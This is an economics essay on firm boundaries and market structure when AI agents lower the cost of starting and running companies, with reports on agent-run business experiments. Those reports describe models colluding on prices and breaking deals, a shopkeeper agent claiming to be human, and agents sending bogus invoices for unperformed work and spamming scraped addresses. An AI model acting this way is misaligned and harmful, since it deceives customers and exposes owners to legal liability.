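# Firm boundaries and market structure when AI agents make companies nearly free to start

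## Why do firms exist, and what limits their size?

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that explains why companies exist, why some stay tiny while others employ hundreds of thousands of people, and which tasks they do themselves and which they buy from others. The line between those two sets of tasks is called the firm boundary. Economists began asking in the 1930s why it falls where it does. The question has new practical importance because of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code, answering customers or paying suppliers, with little supervision.

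Ten years ago, a person who wanted to sell appointment software to hairdressers needed at least one programmer, someone to answer the phone and probably a part-time bookkeeper. Now the same person can register a company online, leave the programming and most customer questions to AI agents, and employ nobody. This is an agent-run company, a business with one human owner or very few people, in which AI agents do most of the daily work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote the sort of instruction that developers would like AI agents to handle: make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. If one person can get that far alone, it is not obvious why anyone would still need a large firm. Most of the answers that economists have given depend much more on the cost of dealing with other people than on the number of workers a product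 requires.

### Coase and the cost of using the market

Ronald Coase, the British economist who first posed the problem clearly, encountered it as a student in London. His teachers held that prices coordinate an economy without anyone in charge. Lenin had said that Russia would be run as one big factory, and many Western economists replied that this was impossible. Yet the West had factories too, some of them enormous, and managers planned what happened inside them. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled wondering why managers were needed if prices did all the coordinating.

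Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market has costs beyond the price paid. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect what arrives and settle any dispute. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm saves some of them by replacing many narrow contracts with one broad one. Coase described employment as a contract in which a person agrees, for a wage, to follow an employer's directions within certain limits. A restaurant owner who hires a cook in March does not have to negotiate each dish or know what the September menu will require, because the contract lets the owner decide the details later. That is why firms tend to form around labour, where the buyer often cannot say in advance exactly what the work will be.

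Frank Knight, an economist at Chicago, had argued instead that firms exist because of uncertainty. Confident people with good judgment take on the risk and guarantee wages to more cautious people, and in return they direct their work. Coase objected that people with good judgment can sell it as advice, or make contracts with producers, without directing anyone. He still thought uncertainty mattered, but because it makes detailed contracts hard to write.

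Firms save on transaction costs, but Coase argues that one big firm does not produce everything because firms also face a coordination cost, the cost of directing, informing and monitoring the people who do the work. That cost rises as an owner takes on more tasks, especially tasks that differ in kind or are done far apart. Owners of larger firms also make more mistakes about how to use people and equipment. Large firms may also have to pay more for some inputs, for example because capable people often prefer running a small business to heading a department in a big one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

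An example with invented numbers shows how transaction costs and organising costs together set a firm's size. Suppose a task costs the same to perform inside or outside the firm, buying it outside adds $20 in transaction costs, and organising the nth task inside adds 2n dollars. The firm takes on ten tasks and buys the eleventh, which would cost $22 to organise. Now suppose the telephone halves the organising cost to n dollars. If it also lowers the transaction cost to $16, the firm expands to 16 tasks, but if it lowers the transaction cost to $8, the firm shrinks to eight. Coase noted in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions change both costs, and that the effect on firm size depends on which one falls more. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate and monitor compliance very cheaply. That argument concerns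 transaction costs, so the effect on firm size also depends on how much AI agents lower the cost of organising work inside the firm.

Governments can also shift firm boundaries. A sales tax applies to transactions between firms but not to the same transactions within a firm, so it tends to make firms larger. Coase doubted, however, that such rules had brought firms into existence.

### Contracts, ownership and hold-up

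Coase's rule is hard to test if economists can choose which transaction costs to count after seeing how a deal was organized. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize, accepted this complaint. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) wrote that positive transaction costs seemed to be everywhere, so an economist could invoke one to explain any arrangement. The remedy was to specify in advance which dealings would go badly on a market.

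Williamson assumed that people cannot foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. He also assumed that although most people keep their word most of the time, some will exploit a gap when the stakes are high, which he called opportunism. The danger is greatest when one side has invested in something that loses much of its value with any other partner. Suppose that ten programmers bid to build a bakery's ordering system. A year later, only the winner understands the code, so nobody else can seriously compete for the renewal. The bakery doesn't have this problem with flour, because it can buy from another mill. Williamson predicted that firms would buy generic things on the market, bring specialised, unpredictable work in-house, and use long-term contracts for some cases in between.

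Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of this prediction by 2006 and, citing reviews by other researchers, described them as broadly supportive. Much of this work examines whether companies make or buy a particular input, so it is stronger evidence for the account of where boundaries fall than for any account of how large a whole company will become.

Williamson sharpened Coase's question about what limits a firm's total size by asking why a large firm can't buy many small ones, leave them alone, and intervene only when that would help. If it could, it would never do worse than the small firms and would sometimes do better, so one firm should end up owning everything. The plan fails because it depends on promises that are hard to enforce. Suppose a restaurant chain buys a popular café and tells the former owner, now its manager, to carry on as before and keep the profits. Headquarters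 now controls the accounts and can charge the café more for supplies or overheads, while the manager has less reason to look after ovens that belong to someone else. Neither side can easily prove that the other broke the deal. The chain also has more office politics than the café had. Large firms therefore lose some of the drive of small ones, even when their managers intend to preserve it.

In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart revised the argument and put it in mathematical form. They argued that owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever a contract about it leaves out. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates the theory with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract that requires pure coal but cannot list every impurity. Ten years later, ash becomes a problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to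 burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because hauling coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant. This is an example of hold-up, the risk that a partner demands better terms after you have made an investment useful only with that partner.

In the Grossman and Hart model, the two sides do reach a deal when they bargain later, but the prospect of that bargaining distorts their earlier investments. A plant owner who foresees the squeeze may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport for decades. Buying the mine removes that fear, since the plant's owner can then order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. But a mine owner who becomes an employee needs permission to act on a good idea and may have to share the gains, and so has less reason to develop one.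 Whether the two should merge depends on whose investment matters more. Buying the mine also achieves little if nobody else could run it, because an indispensable manager can hold up an employer as easily as a customer.

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole seriously challenged this theory. They showed that people who cannot describe future events in advance may still be able to write a contract that works, provided they can foresee how much those events would be worth to them. The contract sets up a procedure that later makes it worthwhile for each side to report honestly what happened. In that case, gaps in the description do not by themselves explain why ownership matters. According to an article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about research, the argument led Hart to abandon the older theory in nearly all of his recent work. The criticism is a serious problem for the model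 but less so for the observation behind it, since ordinary commercial contracts seldom contain such procedures.

### Supervision and hierarchy

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that Coase had put too much weight on authority. An employer who tells a typist which letter to type, they said, has no more power than a shopper who tells a grocer which tin to hand over, since either can only take their business elsewhere. In their view, a firm is distinguished by teamwork that nobody can divide into separate contributions. When three people carry a piano upstairs, the customer can see whether it arrives but not who was barely lifting, so each is tempted to ease off. The team does better if one person specialises in watching the others, and that person will watch carefully only if they keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. This monitor is the owner, and the firm is the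 set of contracts between the owner and the other members of the team. The theory suggests one limit on a firm's size, because a monitor can watch only so many people. It fits removal crews better than companies in which managers can measure each person's output.

Large companies get round the limit by hiring managers to supervise other managers, but Williamson (1967) proposed in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that a little control is lost at every level. The head of a hotel chain may decide to be generous with refunds, but regional managers hear that they should be flexible, and the front desk ends up handing guests a form. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on AI and company boundaries, sets out the model using a factor β, the share of control that remains after each layer, which is below 1. If β is 0.9 and every boss directs ten people, an owner three levels above the front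 line has 1,000 workers who produce what 729 perfectly directed workers would, because the losses multiply. With a fourth level, 10,000 workers produce what 6,561 would. Staff grow tenfold but output grows only ninefold, and the company also pays for an extra layer of managers. At some size, another layer costs more than it brings in.

That conclusion depends on how supervision works. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that managers may lose less control if employees cannot predict when someone will check on them, which would loosen the limit on firm size.

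In Williamson's model hierarchy loses information, whereas in Luis Garicano's 2000 theory it reduces the knowledge that each worker needs. Staff at the bottom learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones up, so the company doesn't have to train everyone in everything. Suppose each adviser at a software help desk takes ten calls a day and passes two to an expert, who spends 15 minutes on each. The expert can handle 32 calls in an eight-hour day, enough to support 16 advisers. If training gets cheaper and advisers learn enough to pass on only one call a day, the expert can support 32 advisers. The expert can also support 32 if the advisers learn nothing new but better communication halves the expert's time on each call. Cheaper training moves decisions down to the advisers, while better communication lets the company rely more on the expert.

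Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) surveyed the early empirical work in *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* and reported that it confirmed many of the theory's main implications. Both had helped develop the theory, and they described the evidence as young.

### Scale, entry and three kinds of cost

The theories so far concern the boundary of a single firm. Two further ideas explain how many firms a market can hold. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a firm's cost per unit is close to the lowest possible. Under free entry, new firms keep joining a market until another one could not cover its costs.

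In a hypothetical town, 1,200 small businesses each buy a year of bookkeeping. Serving one client costs $500, and each bookkeeping firm also has a fixed cost of $20,000 a year. Clients prefer a nearby firm, so firms can charge more than $500, but this margin shrinks as more firms enter. If the margin is $600 divided by the number of firms, then with six firms it is $100, and each firm's 200 clients bring in just enough to cover its fixed cost. A seventh firm would cut each firm's earnings before fixed costs to about $14,700, so no seventh firm stays. If the fixed cost fell to $5,000, the town could support twelve firms with 100 clients each.

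| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that survive | Clients per firm | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6 | 200 | $600 |
| $5,000 | 12 | 100 | $550 |

The arithmetic follows a model that the economist Steven Salop published in 1979, in which the number of firms is √(600 × 1,200 / F), where F is the fixed cost. Cutting F to a quarter only doubles the number of firms, because new rivals also push prices down. Minimum efficient scale falls as well. If "close to the lowest possible" means within 10% of the $500 floor, that scale is 400 clients at the higher fixed cost and 100 at the lower. The six original firms never reached 400 clients, but they survived because clients valued having a firm nearby.

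The example has a single fixed cost, but people who talk about cheap start-ups often treat three different costs as one. The first is registering the company, which takes a form, a fee and perhaps a licence. The second is running it, which includes building the product, keeping the accounts, answering customers and meeting legal duties. The third is winning customers, which means getting strangers to notice the company and trust it enough to pay. Coase suspected that part of this last cost would never go away, writing in a footnote that retailing costs could disappear only if consumers gave up choosing.

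Suppose each bookkeeping firm's $20,000 fixed cost consists of $500 for registration and licences, $14,500 for software and office work, and $5,000 for marketing. Making registration free would still leave the town with six firms. If software and office work fell to $1,500 instead, the fixed cost would be $7,000 and ten firms could survive. But those ten firms would compete for the same 1,200 clients and might bid up the price of advertisements. If marketing rose to $18,000 a firm, the fixed cost would return to $20,000 and only six firms could survive.

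## How much of a company can AI agents start and run?

The bookkeeping example divided the cost of a new company into registering it, running it and winning customers. AI agents have changed those costs unevenly. Registration was already quick before agents. The large savings come from running the company, because agents now do most of the daily work in some small online companies. They are still poor at getting strangers to pay. In the 2026 experiments where agents had to find customers without help, no business made a profit.

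### The work of an online company, step by step

Suppose the person who wants to sell appointment software to hairdressers starts today. Ordinary software handles registration, which is mostly form-filling. Atlas, a service from the payments company Stripe, registers a company, obtains its tax number and supplies standard legal documents. A founder can have the company, a bank account and a way to accept payments within two business days, according to Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*. Carey works on Atlas, but any customer can check this claim. Since January 2025, companies registered through Atlas have been able to charge customers before their tax number arrives. Founders outside the United States had sometimes waited five months for one. The founder pays Atlas a fee and usually pays the state an annual charge, and has to prove to the bank that a real person is behind the company.

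The next step is building the product, which used to be the largest expense. Claire Vo was a full-time technology executive in late 2023 when she built ChatPRD, an app that helps product managers write specifications. She recalled copying and pasting from ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Agents now write the code, run it, fix the errors and put the website online, so the copying is no longer necessary.

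Larger software can still be expensive, because AI companies such as Anthropic charge by use. Suppose rebuilding a big program costs $100,000 in AI fees and saves a year's work by five programmers who earn $150,000 each. The fees are far less than the $750,000 in salaries, but few solo founders have $100,000. An app for hairdressers would need a small fraction of that code, but its owner would still have to know what hairdressers want and test the app well enough to catch errors such as double bookings.

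Taking payments requires an account with a processor, which keeps a small part of each sale. Agents can send payment links, start subscriptions and issue refunds, but owners have to decide how much money an agent may move by itself. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper in the company's offices that could collect money from customers but could not pay suppliers, so that a human would check every purchase.

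Marketing is the weakest step. An agent can write a hundred advertisements in an afternoon, but the founder pays the same price as everyone else to run them. Email costs almost nothing to send, so agents tend to send too much of it, and email providers then block them.

Customer service suits agents well because most questions repeat. *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that ChatPRD uses nine agents with separate jobs, including one that answers sales enquiries and another that manages founder Claire Vo's calendar. Each reply uses paid computing, so costs rise with the number of customers. The owner still handles unusual complaints and people who try to trick the agent. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test its AI shopkeeper, they found several ways to get things free.

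Agents can also keep the order ledger up to date, since the bank and the payment processor already hold the records. The owner signs the tax return and pays the penalty if it is wrong. Compliance is harder because someone has to notice that a rule applies. Anthropic's agents were ready to fix a price for onions they would buy months later, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. The shopkeeper agent also offered a colleague $10 an hour to act as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage. An owner who knew neither rule would have broken the law without knowing it.

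### Experiments in which an AI ran the business

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, has run most of the public experiments. It began in late 2024 with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model manages a vending machine for a year, over tens of thousands of steps. Early models could not run the machine reliably for that long. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own history, recounts that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrongly concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

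A harder version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, and says even the top models reach only a small fraction of that. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a variant in which three models ran rival machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182, which is not directly comparable with the $63,000 because competition pushes prices down. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

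In Project Vend, an AI agent ran a real shop in an Anthropic lunchroom. The first version lost money. Staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second version, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better records, which always showed what it had paid for an item. Anthropic also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose, waits grew longer, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required research among the changes that helped most.

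Anthropic also installed an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. Unlike the owner in Alchian and Demsetz's theory, the AI executive had nothing at stake in its monitoring. A separate agent that handled only T-shirts and other custom goods did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles. People still stocked the shelves and stepped in when customers were difficult.

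By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, was telling Fortune (2026) that humans could hardly run the office vending machine much better. Petersson has a stake in that conclusion, and the setting is easy. The customers work in the building and walk past the machine every day, so the agent never has to find them.

Agents have had more trouble running shops with rent and staff. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave one agent, Luna, a gift shop in San Francisco and another, Mona, a café in Stockholm. Luna hires staff, buys stock and sets prices, though its answers in a Sherwood News interview mentioned a board of advisers at Andon Labs who help with some things. Luna had spent about $13,000 when a reporter visited for Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* and found that the selection of goods felt off. Mona dealt with Swedish permits but also ordered 120 eggs for a café without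 a stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Willison (2026) relays that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

Luna's memory failed too. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written. Early coverage of the café was cheerful, as the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests. By September, technews reported, the shop and the café were both losing money, with high rents and wages to pay. Andon Labs expects them to become profitable as models improve, and says that management has already improved with each new model.

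Online businesses avoid the rent, but no customers walk past them. Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real businesses, gave GPT 5.6 Sol a working iPhone app with 61 users, $350 and 24 hours to make it grow. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs praises the agent's engineering. The agent made several useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue. The bank balance fell by about $100, and Bottleneck Labs put the whole loss at $447, most of which was presumably the cost of running the model.

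Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger test in September. Seven leading models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, and it then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Another model sat idle for more than 40 hours straight. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, but an owner who was not monitoring the model might not have known about them until the police made contact.

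The newest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents could not contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). They had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and payment processing. All 15 businesses lost money. Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk made four sales each and still lost $177 and $134. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, having spent only $65 per business on advertising.

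These results are weak evidence about whether such businesses could eventually make a profit. Seventy-seven hours is a very short time, plenty of human founders would also have lost money by the third day, and neither company ran human founders alongside the agents for comparison. The results are better evidence that finding customers is the difficult step, because the agents built working shops within days but then had almost no customers.

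### Companies with one person and no staff

The best-known company of this kind is Polsia, which Ben Broca founded in December 2025. It sells an AI "co-founder" that, by the company's account, builds and runs an entire business (Garfinkle, *The one-person unicorn*, 2026). Within months it had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million in revenue in 2026, according to 凤凰网. Agents answer customers, sign them up, help write the code and process refunds. Chowdhry reports in *Polsia* that the company raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, and cites a LinkedIn post in which the founder, under the name Ben Cera, claimed "one human" and "zero employees".

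These figures come from the founder, and outsiders cannot check them against published accounts because Polsia is private. The post also includes a $10 million annual run rate, which is normally a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, not money already earned. If both numbers are right, the average customer pays about $83 a month. Most customers are people hoping to start a business. Polsia's sales therefore show that many people want an agent-run company, but not whether the companies it builds make money.

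ChatPRD, which has a longer record, has about 100,000 users, and Vo expects a profit of at least $1 million this year. She told International Business Times that she remains its only full-time human employee, while the Journal reported that she hired an engineer after nine months alone. Both can be true if the engineer works part-time or has left, but "no employees" is a loose description. Vo thinks people exaggerate how easy AI made it, and credits her industry contacts and reputation, which the agents in the December experiment lacked.

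Troy Johnston's business in Orlando is probably closer to what most solo founders could hope for. Johnston used AI to write an app that helps people use their credit card benefits. The business has no employees and, by Johnston's account, makes about $3,000 a month and is growing. Johnston worries that anyone else could now build the same app. After nearly 20 years at the telephone company Verizon, Samir Ahmad started a coaching and consulting business with an AI-written plan and AI help with marketing, but it wound down within months and Ahmad went back to a corporate job.

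### The costs that remain

Computing is the cost that founders most often underestimate. In a three-day test, Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent about $2,800 on AI use and only $360 on everything else, although almost all of them were idle for most of the test. At that rate of $400 per agent every three days, running one agent would cost about $4,000 a month, more than Johnston's app earns. Broca lost money on many customers because of the fees for using Claude, and later switched to free open-source models from China. These models still need computers to run on, but their users don't pay the developer for each request.

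A budget with invented numbers shows how the other costs add up. An app with 300 customers who each pay $10 a month takes in $3,000 a month.

| Monthly item | Cost | Rises with customers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI use, at $2 per customer | $600 | Yes |
| Advertising to replace 30 customers who leave, at $30 each | $900 | Yes |
| Card fees, at 3% plus 30 cents per payment | $180 | Yes |
| Refunds to 10 customers | $100 | Yes |
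| Hosting and other software | $120 | Barely |
| Accountant, filing fees and insurance | $200 | Barely |
| Total | $2,100 | |

The owner keeps $900, or $20 an hour if the app takes 45 hours of attention a month. If heavier use raised the AI bill to $5 per customer, the owner would keep nothing, which is roughly the problem Broca had.

Only $320 of these costs is fixed, so the company covers its bills with about 80 customers. By the 10% yardstick from the bookkeeping example, its minimum efficient scale is about 540 customers, not counting the owner's time. One person with agents could probably serve that many. Cheap agents make very small companies possible, but most of the money in this budget is spent on things that a hundred small companies would each have to buy.

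The owner's attention is harder to price. A solo owner is like the expert at Garicano's help desk, whose time limits how much the firm can handle. If agents settle 98% of 500 messages a day and each remaining one takes 15 minutes, the owner works two and a half hours. At 2,000 messages, the owner would need ten hours. The company then has to hire someone, accept worse answers or wait for better agents.

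Liability stays with the owner as well. In *一人公司爆火！AI智能体当员工，个体创业时代真的到来？*, a column on one-person AI companies in China, 龚 (2026) points out that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility for a false claim in an advertisement or an image that infringes copyright. Unlike a large company, a solo founder may have no one else who might catch such a mistake and no money to settle the claim.

### Where the model stops working

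The clearest limit is physical work. People stocked Anthropic's fridge and made the sandwiches in Stockholm, and their wages are part of why the café loses money. An agent can take over the ordering and the rota, which saves a manager's time but doesn't reduce the largest bills. In the column, 龚 says building work and custom manufacturing face the same limit, and expects one-person companies to do best where the product is digital and the work divides into standard steps, such as translation, graphic design or online trade.

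In licensed work, an agent may be able to draft a medical letter or a set of accounts, but the law often requires a qualified person to approve it and take responsibility for it. Agents could let a doctor run a practice without a receptionist or a billing clerk, but opening one would still require a licence, so the number of qualified people still limits the number of firms.

Customers signing large contracts need to trust that the supplier will still be there next year. If a hospital builds its staff rota around one founder's software, the founder could use that dependence to demand better terms (hold-up), fall ill or lose interest. The hospital may reasonably prefer to pay more for a supplier with 50 employees. Founders can offer insurance or leave a copy of the code with a third party, but both cost money and neither provides a person who understands the system. ChatPRD sells to financial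 and healthcare companies, but it helps their staff write planning documents, and a customer could replace it fairly easily if Vo closed the company.

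## Does cheaper dealing between firms make firms smaller?

A hospital that hesitates to depend on one founder's software is weighing a transaction cost. If AI agents made such costs much smaller, big customers could buy more from tiny suppliers and do less themselves. Coase's rule alone does not imply that firms in general would shrink, because agents also make it cheaper to organise work inside a firm.

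The telephone example extends to AI agents, again with invented numbers. A firm needs 30 tasks done, and each costs the same to perform inside or outside the firm. Buying a task outside adds t dollars, and organising the nth task inside adds c × n dollars, so the firm does t/c tasks itself.

| | t | c | Tasks done inside (t/c) | Transaction and organising costs for all 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
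| Before agents | $100 | $10 | 10 | $2,550 |
| Agents mostly help with buying | $20 | $5 | 4 | $570 |
| Agents mostly help with organising | $50 | $2 | 25 | $900 |
| Agents cut both by four-fifths | $20 | $2 | 10 | $510 |

The ratio of t to c determines how many tasks the firm keeps. When both fall by four-fifths, the firm keeps the same ten tasks. The bill drops in every row, so we can't tell whether a company will grow or shrink from the fact that agents save it a lot of money.

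The table measures size by the number of tasks. A company that does only four tasks could sell to half the country, and one that does 25 could employ nobody if agents do the work. Theories of firm boundaries mostly concern tasks, while the statistics mostly count employees or sales. Some of the disagreement about firm size comes from confusing these measures.

### The case for smaller firms

Shahidi and colleagues explain in detail why t might fall a long way. The owner of a small hotel that needs a new boiler might ring three installers, because each call takes 20 minutes and the hotel is busy. An agent can ask 60, compare what each quote includes and check afterwards that the work matches. It can also bargain for longer. In standard models of bargaining, both sides want to finish soon because their time is scarce, but an agent's main limit is the cost of computing, so it can open talks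 with many sellers months ahead and wait.

Agents could also make better matching methods practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised a procedure that pairs members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. It works only if everyone ranks their options, and hardly anyone will rank thousands of candidates. An agent could rank them using a paragraph about what its owner wants. If a company could fill a two-week job this way as reliably as it assigns an employee now, it would have less reason to keep the employee.

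Shahidi and colleagues predict large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't give the direction, so they do not claim that firms will shrink. Most of their chapter is about shoppers. They also warn that messages that are easy to send can swamp the people who receive them, which would push the cost of using a market back up. Today's agents are also uneven bargainers. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, sold tungsten cubes at a loss.

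Rothschild, in a published comment on the chapter, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, argues that agents able to talk in ordinary language could cut the cost of communication between companies almost to nothing. But the owner of a large platform such as Amazon or Expedia, Rothschild adds, can restrict outside agents and so keep it hard for customers to leave. In that case t falls only as far as the platforms allow.

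Rothschild also separates agents that assist from agents that transact. An agent that gives the hotel owner a shortlist of five boilers saves hours, and a bad suggestion does little harm because the owner still decides. An agent that signs the contract can do much more damage. Shortlists lower search costs, but contracting costs fall much less until owners let agents commit their money, and they have good reasons to hesitate. Rothschild does object to judging agents against a perfect standard, and the owner who rang three installers probably didn't get the best price either.

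Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek make a more specific prediction in *The Headless Firm*. Their argument starts with software components. If ten components all have to work with one another, someone has to maintain up to 45 connections, and with 100 components, up to 4,950. That made it expensive to combine many small suppliers. If every component connects to one shared standard instead, ten components need ten connections and 100 need 100. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software.

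With such a standard, a company could hand each step of a job to a different specialist, while a thin layer of software passes the work along. Klein and Wieczorek call this company headless because the part that customers see is separate from the part that does the work. The company still has to check the results, and their argument depends on how that cost grows. In their formula, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs

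b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The b term covers checking each supplier's work separately. The exponent γ (gamma) is below 1 if the company can reuse checks for many suppliers. The d term covers checking that the pieces fit together, and q is the share of suppliers whose work depends on one another's.

With b and d set to 1 and γ to 0.5, checking independent suppliers costs 2 with four suppliers and 4 with 16. If a quarter of them depend on one another, it costs 6 with four suppliers and 68 with 16. Translating a brochure into 16 languages is close to the independent case, but payroll is not, because the hours, tax, pension and bank records all have to agree. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their model fails for core financial ledgers and safety-critical control systems.

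Klein and Wieczorek call the formula's k² term a worst case, since a company can check a sample of the connections. They assume that γ is below 1 rather than deriving it, and their evidence so far is anecdotal. The model also needs a machine-readable description of how work gets done. Most companies don't have one, because much of that knowledge exists only in employees' heads. Both men founded Mantix, which builds software for this kind of business, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast.

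Cheaper dealing between firms would not be enough to shrink them, because AI also helps managers supervise. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge this and argue that the outcome depends on how fast knowledge changes. Suppose learning a field's rules costs $60,000. A specialist can spread that over 100 clients, but dealing with the specialist costs each client $10,000 a year. If the rules change once in ten years, a firm that does the work itself pays about $6,000 a year, so it has no reason to hire the specialist. If the rules change every year, the firm would pay $60,000 a year to do the work itself, but only $10,600 to use the specialist, including its $600 share of the learning cost.

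Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect AI to favour larger firms in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, and smaller ones in law, medicine, compliance and software. Coase made a similar guess in a footnote, writing that frequent price changes probably raise the cost of organising a firm more than the cost of using the market.

Klein and Wieczorek's argument weakens if agents make it cheap for a firm to keep its own knowledge up to date. If an agent could read the new rules and revise the firm's procedures for $8,000 a year, the firm would do the work itself even in the fast-changing field. They describe something like this in software, where coding agents let companies write small tools that they used to rent. A company that replaces a subscription with its own tool takes on another task, in one of the fields where they predict firms will break up. They have not tested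 the prediction against data on firm sizes over time.

### Costs that agents leave in place

Cheaper negotiation does little about hold-up, because in Grossman and Hart's model the damage is done when firms decide how much to invest, before any bargaining starts. Even if agents negotiated perfectly for both the power plant and the coal mine, the plant owner would have the same fear of being held up. Agents would help only if they made the contract more complete or the investment less specialised.

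Agents may well make investments in software less specialised. If only one programmer understands a bakery's ordering system, the bakery could have an agent read the code and explain it to anyone who wants to bid for the renewal. Agents would not do the same for investments tied to a location, such as a coal mine.

But agents also create new kinds of dependence. Klein and Wieczorek expect a specialist agent to learn from a client's emails and contracts until it can tell why deals fail and which customers are about to leave. They present this knowledge, which a rival could not easily copy, as an advantage for the supplier, but it also gives the client reason to fear price rises. The client's dependence is also hard to reconcile with their claim that clients could replace a poor agent instantly. Grossman and Hart's theory suggests that clients could partly protect themselves by keeping ownership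 of the records the agent learns from.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes a similar danger for suppliers. Customers increasingly ask a general-purpose AI assistant, which chooses the specialist services to use. An open standard specifies how the assistant calls a service, but not which one it chooses. A supplier that has adapted its service to one assistant depends on the company that runs that assistant. The company also sees what customers ask for and can use this information to build a competing service.

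Hydari and Muzaffar's main argument, which they apply to several kinds of work, concerns responsibility. A company that sends work out cheaply may still have to keep the evidence, review the result, sign it and answer for it. Whether it can pass on that responsibility depends on how much it costs to check the result and on whether law and custom allow someone else to take the blame.

| Work | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Their prediction |
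|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures from standard documents | Low | Yes | Buy it |
| Finding legal precedents | Low | Yes | Buy it |
| Signing off an audit | High | No | Keep control of it |
| Supporting a doctor's decision | High | No | Keep control of it |
| Drafting a legal document, then filing it | Low to moderate for the draft, high for the filing | Not for the filing | Buy the draft, keep the filing |
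| Scoring a supplier's risk, then approving the supplier | Moderate for the score, high for the approval | Not for the approval | Buy the score, keep the approval |

In an audit, AI can fetch invoices, compare them with contracts and flag odd payments, and an audit firm could buy all of that from others. But a bank has no reason to rely on the signed opinion unless it is backed by a file of evidence and a responsible auditor. Easier checking would not always let work move outside the firm either. A lawyer, for example, remains responsible for a court filing even if software has verified every citation in it.

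Walmart's automated system for negotiating with suppliers shows a similar split. According to an earlier account cited by Hydari and Muzaffar, the system negotiates, but Walmart sets the limits, decides when a person takes over and keeps the power of approval.

A company that outsources this kind of work too readily may accumulate policies it doesn't keep track of. A clerk who tells an outside agent to approve refunds under $200 has made company policy that nobody has recorded, tested or compared with the official rules. After a few years there may be hundreds of such instructions, some contradicting others. Hydari and Muzaffar call the eventual cost of sorting them out "rule debt."

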